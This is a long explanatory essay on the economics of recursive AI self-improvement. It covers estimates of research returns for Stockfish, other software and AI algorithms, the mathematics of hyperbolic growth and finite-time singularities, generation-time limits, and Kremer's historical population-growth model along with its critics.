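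Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent a year, so a naive estimate of r is 2.4. The full statistical fit gave a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r only 0.825.

The gap arises because Stockfish was far from a balanced path. With the fitted values, λ g_R is about 0.09 and β g_A is about 0.26 in the equation for the growth rate of g_A, so the growth rate of efficiency should have been shrinking by about 17 per cent a year. On a balanced path, testing that grew by 23 per cent a year would support progress of only about 19 per cent a year. The rest of the 55 per cent came from opportunities that the developers were using up faster than extra testing could make up for.

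The evidence that effort matters is stronger here than in the American data. If effort had no effect, including it would improve the fit this much by chance only about once in 250 times. But the standard error of r is 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1. Causation may also run the other way, because people may run more tests in years when the program is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

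They also estimated r for four other kinds of software. Computer vision programs recognise what is in an image. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, and for these A measures how little practice they need. SAT solvers work out whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. They had just one figure for the speed of progress in each field, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing in it.

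| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Naive r | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

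With so little data, they had to start from a guess about r and narrow it using the one observation. The starting guess had a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. That range is wide enough not to determine the answer, but the starting guess still influences it, which may be partly why the estimate for linear programming is so close to 1. Three of the four intervals include 1. All four medians are far above the 0.25 to 0.3 for the whole economy, so the best guess is that software research runs into diminishing returns much more slowly than research in general.

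### AI research, where r is close enough to 1 to matter

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researcher, worked on improving it. They warn that existing answers rest on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. The answer depends heavily on whether r for AI software is above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI that improved itself on fixed computing power would do so at an ever faster rate.

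Here, A is algorithmic efficiency. If it triples in a year, developers can train a model as capable as last year's with a third of the computation. Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much computation models needed to reach a chosen level of capability, or by fitting a statistical model to data from many AI systems.

Estimates of how fast language-model algorithms are improving vary widely, though all of them are high. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated a factor of 3 a year for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two others, about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about 3 from a study of openly available models. A 2025 study that Ho worked on found a factor of 6, 10 or 20 a year, depending on the method. In *The least understood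 driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10 a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his answer might change from day to day.

The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so the trend for a given level of capability may rest on a handful of models. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Taking the median of many such comparisons removes the absurd results, but the medians can still be high, as in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

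The statistical models avoid such outliers by making more assumptions. Ho's model assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Developers also tune their AI models to do well on published tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. One lower estimate is that the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

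The fullest treatment of research effort is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory does research with people, computers that run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that write code. Cunningham and colleagues combine these inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. They reason that a laboratory that spends its money well will shift it between inputs until an extra dollar brings the same progress on any of them. If such a laboratory spends half its budget on staff, 1 per cent more staff adds half a per cent to its research effort.

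The number of employees at the leading laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year between 2023 and 2025. Cunningham and colleagues approximate the growth in computing power for experiments by the growth in the total supply of AI chips, about 3.3 times a year. The two rates may differ, since the laboratories may have given experiments a rising or falling share of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a lower figure of 2.6 times a year for computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort roughly triples every year, combine this with the older estimate that algorithmic efficiency also triples, and get an r of 1.

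That leaves out the AI systems doing research, for which they found no usable spending data. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this input took 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that pace for a year, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold that year instead of threefold. The table gives r for different combinations of yearly gains in efficiency and effort. Because growth compounds, each entry is the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the effort gain.

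| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effort grows 2 times a year | Effort grows 3 times a year | Effort grows 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Every value along the edges of this table is defensible, and the resulting r ranges from 0.5 to 3.3. Ho writes that moving from 3 to 10 times a year should raise existing estimates of r several-fold. By this formula, it roughly doubles them, which is still enough to put most of them above 1.

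The progress and staffing figures have to cover the same years, though. Ho's 10 includes recent gains from the later stages of training, and he thinks progress may have sped up in the last few years, while the staffing figures are mostly older. Dividing this year's progress by the research growth of three years ago gives too high an r if research growth has sped up since. I would therefore put more weight on the middle of the table than on its bottom left corner.

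### Help that the ratio misses

Most measures of software research count people, but AI researchers have also had far more computing power for their experiments every year, thanks to the chip industry and investors. Suppose that staff double each year, computing power grows 3.3 times and algorithmic efficiency triples. Counting only staff gives an r of 1.6, while counting staff and computing power with equal weights gives 1.2. The estimate for computer vision in the earlier table is probably too high for the same reason, because it counts authors but not computers.

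Some help from other fields never appears in anyone's research budget. In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and they had not invented neural networks. Let H be the state of such outside technology, with an effect on research measured by an exponent σ. The condition for a balanced path becomes

β g_A = λ g_R + σ g_H.

If outside technology accounts for 30 per cent of the right-hand side, the true r is 30 per cent below g_A/g_R, so an observed ratio of 1.2 means an r of 0.84. Bloom and colleagues dropped some promising cases for similar reasons. They had a long record of the falling price of artificial light, for example, but did not know how to add up the research behind the generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that all contributed to the decline.

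The correction does not always make AI progress look weaker. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. In such an economy, a spillover from chips to software is a reason to lower r for software alone. But if AI also speeds up chip research, the same spillover speeds up software progress. The lower r is therefore right for estimating what software could do with hardware frozen, but too pessimistic if both improve.

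*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge, argues that AI models improved mainly because developers trained them on better data, and that the algorithms changed less. The older model Llama 2 probably beats the newer Qwen 3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody wants that skill, and developers now choose or manufacture data to teach the skills people want. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had about a billion dollars in revenue, and Millidge thinks most of it came from the big AI laboratories.

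Ho finds much of this convincing. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet progress of 10 times a year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency. Better data could account for part of that difference. In an early case of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the large model's abilities for 3 per cent of the computation. Most such comparisons ignore the computation used to train the large model, which makes the small one look more efficient than it is. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models also found very fast progress.

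If some of the gains came from better data rather than better algorithms, the people who made that data belong in R, because making good data is a kind of research. Leaving them out distorts the estimate of r only if spending on data grew at a different rate from spending on everything else. If it grew faster, the true r is lower than the estimate. Hardly anyone has published figures that would show whether it did.

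A more worrying possibility is that some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, because certain innovations save much more computation in big models than in small ones. A single discovery made years ago would then look like new progress each time someone did a larger training run. Epoch AI's post calls this a good reason to think current estimates of r are drastic overestimates, but doesn't claim to know by how much.

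The choice of measure for A matters here too, since a change of measure that halves β doubles r. This makes comparing r with 1 rather arbitrary for chips or crops. It is less arbitrary for AI, because the comparison is meant to show how many more AI researchers a laboratory could run after an improvement, which fixes the unit. But the available estimates measure the cost of *training* a model to a given standard, while the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of *running* it, and the two costs may not fall at the same speed.

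Better observational data would narrow some of these gaps, but Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would do more. In the most direct experiment Cunningham and colleagues describe, a laboratory would randomly vary the number of staff on each team and measure the team's progress. That is expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. An answer to the question about doubling both would give λ. Learning β would take longer, because the laboratory would have to repeat the exercise after its algorithms had improved and see how much less the same teams could add.

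## Accelerating growth and infinite growth in finite time

The estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Once AI systems do all the research and research effort rises in step with A, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β),

where dA/dt is the yearly increase in A and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate therefore rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. People often call the rising case explosive, but they use the same word for patterns of growth with very different consequences.

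### What "explosive" can mean

Sometimes "growth explosion" means only a one-time rise in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year. An economy that jumped from 2 to 30 per cent a year and stayed there would still be growing exponentially.

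Aghion and colleagues named two more extreme patterns. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. Their example is an economy in which machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is A times K, so machines help make more machines, and output grows at a rate of g + sA, where g is the growth rate of A and s is the share of output saved. Because A rises exponentially, sA eventually exceeds any given number.

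In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Futurists don't always use the word in this sense. Aghion and colleagues think Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the singularity in 1993, was predicting a Type II explosion, while Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, seems to mean Type I.

These names describe the shape of growth but give little information about its speed. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2 per cent a year and doubles every 35 years. This is a Type I explosion, but after 50 years the economy is growing at only 5.4 per cent a year and is five and a half times its original size. If the growth rate had instead jumped once to 30 per cent a year and stayed there, the economy would be more than three million times its original size after 50 years.

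### How a quantity can reach infinity by a certain date

Write x for whatever is growing and ε for the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, so that

dx/dt = k x^(1+ε).

The percentage growth rate is kx^ε, and its starting value is g₀. The easiest way to solve the equation is to look at x^(−ε), which shrinks as x grows. By the chain rule it changes at the rate

−ε x^(−ε−1) × k x^(1+ε) = −εk,

which is a constant. Anything that falls at a constant pace hits zero on a definite date, and x^(−ε) can only be zero if x is infinite. Since x^(−ε) starts at x₀^(−ε), it gets there after x₀^(−ε)/(εk) years, which is the same as

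t* = 1/(ε g₀).

The path of x is x = x₀ (1 − ε g₀ t)^(−1/ε). If x starts growing at 10 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 20 years when ε is 0.5 and after 100 years when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0, x grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

| Years | Growth rate, ε = 0.5 | Size of x, ε = 0.5 | Growth rate, ε = 0.1 | Size of x, ε = 0.1 | Size of x, steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
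| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 4 | 11.1% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 40% | 16 | 11.8% | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 100% | 100 | 12.2% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 19 | 200% | 400 | 12.3% | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | 12.5% | 9.3 | 7.4 |

The growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the product of ε and the years remaining until growth becomes infinite, so it doubles each time half of the remaining years pass. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and world population grew roughly this way for much of history.

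The doubling times also show why x becomes infinite in finite time. Each doubling of x takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Trammell and Korinek use the case where ε is 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. Any number of doublings takes less than two years in total, so x must pass every finite level within two years.

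The date is very sensitive to ε, which for self-improving AI is λ minus β, two numbers that economists can barely measure. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, the values that the *GATE* model uses for software, ε is only 0.08, and a quantity growing at 10 per cent a year would take 125 years to reach infinity. The starting growth rate matters just as much. A quantity that triples every year grows at a continuous rate of 110 per cent, and with an ε of 0.5 it would reach infinity in less than two years.

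### Acceleration without a singularity

With this equation, growth that accelerates always ends in a singularity, because t* is finite whenever ε is above zero. Ord points out that this is a consequence of raising A to a power, which economists do largely because it's convenient. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to reach infinity. If A is rising by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up the time for every gain from the starting level A₀ upwards gives

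t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

As long as f(A) stays positive, A has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = kA^(1+ε), it equals 1/(ε g₀), as before. For f(A) = kA, the integral up to any level A is log(A/A₀)/k, which grows without bound as A increases, so exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A, starting from a value of A above 1. The growth rate is log A, which rises with A, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. The time A takes to reach a given level is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) plus a constant. This grows very slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A₀^(e^t), so the growth rate rises exponentially forever, as it does in a Type I explosion. A slightly steeper function, A (log A)², does produce a singularity.

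This equation is more than a curiosity if the A and the log A come from separate causes. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003, partly because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that only a narrow range of functions lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a little duplication or a slight rise in difficulty would push growth out of that range.

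It is unclear how much this would matter in practice, because the long-run category of an equation can depend on values of A that will never be reached. Suppose that ideas get slightly harder to find and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^0.99 log A. The growth rate eventually falls, but it keeps rising until A passes 10^43.

For the same reason, observers can't infer a singularity from a rising growth rate. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, then 20, then 30, and the pattern continued, it would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. An estimate of r has a similar weakness, because it describes only the measured range of A. Whether A reaches infinity depends on f(A) at every level, and faster growth at one level can make up for slower growth at another. Ord would still count an elasticity of f(A) above 1 as limited evidence for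 a singularity, but he'd also want to know whether the elasticity was rising or falling.

### Each round of improvement takes time

The equations so far assume that A rises smoothly and that every gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics.

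Suppose that A rises once per round, from A to A + f(A). By any given date, the laboratory has completed a finite number of rounds, and each has added a finite amount, so A is finite however steep f is. If f(A) = A², A reaches infinity at a finite date in the smooth equation. With rounds of equal length, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it never becomes infinite.

A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is only possible if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, described such a case in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AIs running on those computers take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2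 + 1/4 + … equals 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Ord turns this into a theorem. If T_n is the length of round n, then A has a singularity exactly when the sum of all the T_n is finite and A would grow past every limit if the rounds went on forever. Rounds of 1/n² years shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, but rounds of 1/n years don't, because their sum eventually exceeds any number of years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had already found the same boundary by improving Solomonoff's model. In his version, there is a singularity if the computers of generation n are n² times as fast as the originals, but not if they are only n times as fast.

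The condition on A is much easier to satisfy. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, so the increases don't have to get larger. Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds. Since he thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, he regards acceleration without a singularity as the normal case.

He illustrates the theorem with two loops, and calculating their growth shows that a singularity has little to do with speed. In the first, round n lasts 1/n years and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two years, yet this loop has no singularity. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds just 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 years, but after 90 years A has only grown from 1 to about 226.

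### A shortest possible round

Ord lists feedback loops of very different lengths. Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, improving pre-training takes months, and redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds. But the quickest loops change only a small part of an AI system, and he expects them to run out of improvements unless the model itself also gets better. Even if AI can shorten the slower loops considerably, each probably has a minimum length.

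A minimum round length limits the growth rate. If each round multiplies A by a constant factor, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, then becomes fast exponential growth once they reach the minimum. The table applies this to Solomonoff's example, in which the first doubling takes 24 months.

| Shortest possible doubling | Computer speed after five years | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
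| 24 months (no speed-up) | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 64 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 512 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 262,144 times | 4,096 times |
| none | infinite after four years | |

Growth can keep accelerating after the rounds stop getting shorter if the gains per round keep increasing. For example, if a laboratory's yearly models were 2, 4 and then 8 times as good as their predecessors, and this pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising. If each round added only a fixed amount, quality would eventually increase linearly.

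Modellers who use smooth equations can reply that the equations don't need to hold for ever. With a one-month minimum, Solomonoff's series is exactly right for the first 46.5 of its 48 months, during which computers become 32 times faster. Ord accepts this reply. Exponential growth is a good model of the early spread of many things that later level off, and hyperbolic growth could be an equally good model of the early part of an AI take-off. If the ceiling on AI capability is many powers of ten above today's level, a smooth model could describe most of the growth and fail only shortly before t*.

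The argument from generation time therefore rules out literally infinite growth, which hardly anyone was defending, but leaves the forecast of rapid acceleration mostly intact. The argument is useful in practice because generation time limits how fast growth can become and can be measured. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

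### Random dates and early warning

Progress also depends on luck, which these equations leave out. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October 2026, models improvements as arriving one at a time at random moments. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and their average arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, so improvements come faster as A rises.

The worked example takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Alan Chan and others, which makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. A λ above 1 means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate work. Progress starts at a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, and the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. The example illustrates the mathematics and is not a forecast.

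| Gain from each improvement | Average time to infinity | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress consists of a few large improvements, the date at which A reaches infinity depends heavily on how long the earliest ones take to arrive. Good and bad luck cancel out if there are many small improvements instead. In this model, luck doesn't affect whether A reaches infinity, because A is certain to reach it if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less.

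Uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37 per cent of its average, whether that average is a year or a week. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a twelve-month response in time, people must start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a wait of 4.5 months, so even starting on the first day would be too late to have that chance.

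The same model shows how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. This is a best case, because she sees each improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. She waits until her chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other is at most 5 per cent.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements she must see | Average time this takes | Average time left before infinity |
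|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

Real observers would usually do worse. A rough calculation suggests that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. She would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement, which affects the warning time more than anything else in the table. But a real observer might have information that the model leaves out, such as a company's own records of how much work its AI systems are doing.

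Uncertainty about ε spreads the possible dates even more widely than luck does. Because t* is 1/(ε g₀), the wait is extremely long if ε is just above zero. One estimate cited by Chan and his co-authors puts r between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90 per cent probability. A distribution that matches this range gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though A is certain to reach infinity eventually, because very long waits are too likely for the average to be finite. Medians and ranges are therefore more informative than an average date.

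A delay in deployment removes the singularity, as one would expect from Ord's argument. Suppose that research effort today depends on the AI of three months ago, because newer systems are still in testing. The AI that will do the research over the next three months already exists and is finite, so progress in those months is finite too. The same is true of every later three-month period, whatever the value of r. This result requires all of the feedback to pass through the delay, so it no longer follows if some improvements can speed up research immediately.

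Growth is still very fast with such a delay. With r at about 1.39, the logarithm of A doubles roughly every 6.4 months in the long run. A system that has improved a thousandfold since the start would then reach a millionfold improvement in about half a year and a trillionfold improvement about half a year later.

### What a singularity in a model means

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes AI capability will become infinite. Chan and his co-authors treat the date as the point where their model breaks down. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. The possibility they consider useful is that AI puts the economy on a path resembling one of these patterns until it runs into limits such as land or energy.

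Physicists also treat singularities as signs that something missing from the equations must take over. If the equation and its parameters are right to begin with, they must stop being right by t* at the latest, but nothing special need happen on that date. (For some measures, reaching infinity would be unremarkable. The average time between a system's errors, for example, becomes infinite when it stops making them.) The absence of a singularity would not make the change manageable. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

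A model with a singularity gives a better estimate of when it will fail than of how much x will have risen by then. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.5 and initial growth of 10 per cent, if the equation stops working when growth reaches 100 per cent a year, it fails in year 18, when x has risen 100-fold. If it instead holds until growth reaches 1,000 per cent, it fails less than two years later, but x has then risen 10,000-fold. The date depends on ε and g₀, which researchers can at least try to estimate from current data. The rise in x depends on the shortest possible round, any ceiling and shortages of other inputs, none of which appear in the equation.

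## Population, ideas and the acceleration of the past

Hyperbolic growth is more plausible if it has happened before, and the usual example is the human population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) attributes the population's growth over the past million years to a feedback loop between people and technology.

### More people, more ideas, more people

He first assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however large the population is. Because ideas are nonrival, doubling the population makes technology improve twice as fast. In the idea production function, this means that research effort is the whole population L, λ is 1 and β is 0, so A grows at the rate δL.

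The second premise comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses on the food supply. Suppose output is A L^(2/3), where the missing third of the exponent belongs to land, whose quantity is fixed. Income per person is then A/L^(1/3), which falls as people crowd onto the land. Above some income y the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. It settles where A/L^(1/3) equals y, which means

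L = (A/y)³.

In this model, better technology (A) increases the population (L) but doesn't make people richer. Doubling A multiplies L by eight, and L grows three times as fast as A.

Together the premises imply that population grows at a rate of 3δL. Writing c for 3δ,

dL/dt = cL², and so L = L₀/(1 − cL₀t).

This is the hyperbola with ε = 1, so a population initially growing at 1 per cent a year would become infinite in a hundred years.

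Growth also accelerates under weaker assumptions. If ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work, the population's growth rate is proportional to L^(λ−β/3), which rises with L as long as r is above one third. Self-improving software needs an r above 1 to accelerate. The threshold is lower for people because doubling A multiplies the number of potential inventors by eight, while doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of AI researchers.

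Postwar growth is evidence against the alternative explanation, that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. Kremer calculates that β would have to be about −3 to match the historical record if people had no effect on ideas. With that β, the rough doubling of A in the decades after the Second World War would have raised its growth rate eightfold, but no such increase occurred.

A more obvious objection is that some of the most populous countries, such as China and India, were poor and produced little new technology in the twentieth century. Kremer answers that ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, and it would be just as rich if it had invented few of them itself. Poverty may also make people less inventive, which complicates comparisons between countries. This matters less for comparisons over time because, if Malthus was right,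 income per person stayed about the same while population grew.

### Growth rates and lost land bridges

To test the loop, Kremer assembled 37 estimates of world population and its growth rate, going back a million years. He fitted a straight line to them and found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth 0.52 percentage points higher. The line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The last column of the table applies that slope to the population in each year.

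| Year | Population | Growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is rough in places. World population fell slightly during the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed a third of Europeans. The slope also depends on the method, rising from 0.52 to 1.1 when the dates are evenly spaced.

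The second test uses the end of the last ice age, when rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, around 10,000 BC. If all five regions started with similar technology and the same population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster technologically.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
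|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the slope) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means to make fire. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer notes that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

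The ranking supports the model better than the numbers do. Reaching the Old World's density by 1500 requires a slope of 3.35 points per billion people, more than six times the slope from the first test. At that slope, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite about 73 years later. Part of the mismatch may come from underestimating the population of 10,000 BC. Large landmasses also differ from small islands in other ways, such as how many plants and animals their people can domesticate, so the ranking cannot show that the number of inventors was the cause.

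### The premise that failed

With the 0.52 slope, world population would have grown from 2.5 billion in 1950 to infinity around 2026. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had calculated the same year in a *Science* article called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The three electrical engineers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates, without an economic model, and extended it to infinity. Kremer presumes the extrapolation was in jest.

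Their curve stayed close to the actual population for a generation. A hyperbola that rises to infinity on that date and passes through the 1960 population of 3.0 billion gives 5.5 billion for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives 29 billion, but the actual figure was under 8 billion. The growth rate had peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined.

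Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they grew richer, not because of famine or war. Demographers call this change the demographic transition, and it broke the link from better technology to more people. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists. Higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time on children, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents also choose more education for each child.

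The loop itself can bring this about. A population can only grow so fast, but in the model technology improves faster and faster, so births eventually fail to keep up and income per person rises. Once income is high enough, further increases lower the birth rate. The first premise still holds after the transition, since people still have ideas. But research effort now grows only as fast as the population and the share of it doing research, and the semi-endogenous model then gives steady growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this account to explain why world output accelerated over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

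### A projection from world output

Output kept growing after people began to have fewer children, so its growth might have continued to accelerate even when population growth did not. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to the history of world output. The shocks have lasting effects because a good decade makes the economy larger, which in this model also makes it grow faster afterwards. Kremer's regression did not account for these effects.

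Roodman's main estimate is that, since 10,000 BC, the growth rate of output has risen in proportion to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised its growth rate by 46 per cent. He gave this estimate in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, an essay by Ben Garfinkel that disputes this pattern. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* summarised Roodman's resulting forecast as a 50 per cent chance of an infinite explosion before 2047.

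Without the shocks, a curve with an exponent of 0.55 reaches infinity in 2047 only if output was growing by nearly 7 per cent a year in 2020. Actual growth before the pandemic was about 3 per cent, which would put the date around 2080. The model's growth rate for an economy of today's size is based on 12,000 years of history, and the economy has already fallen behind that trend.

### A record made largely of guesses

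Garfinkel (2020) asked whether anyone knows enough about ancient growth to fit such a curve. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted a curve to the data up to 1700, he got an exponent on population between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth.

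Most of Kremer's figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) calls most of the atlas's numbers for years before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that there was almost no evidence on Germany before the late Middle Ages, but still gave figures for it. They assumed the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35 per cent of countries. Other datasets offer little independent confirmation, because Angus Maddison's widely used estimates of population and income take many of their early population figures from the atlas.

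Kremer expected errors of this kind to weaken the evidence for his theory, since filling gaps by assuming constant growth hides any acceleration. The estimate for the year 1 could have had the opposite effect. Guinnane says that McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure of 170 million partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. The midpoint of the range given by another demographer, John Durand, was 300 million. The choice between these figures determines whether the data show growth speeding up between the invention of farming and the seventeenth century.

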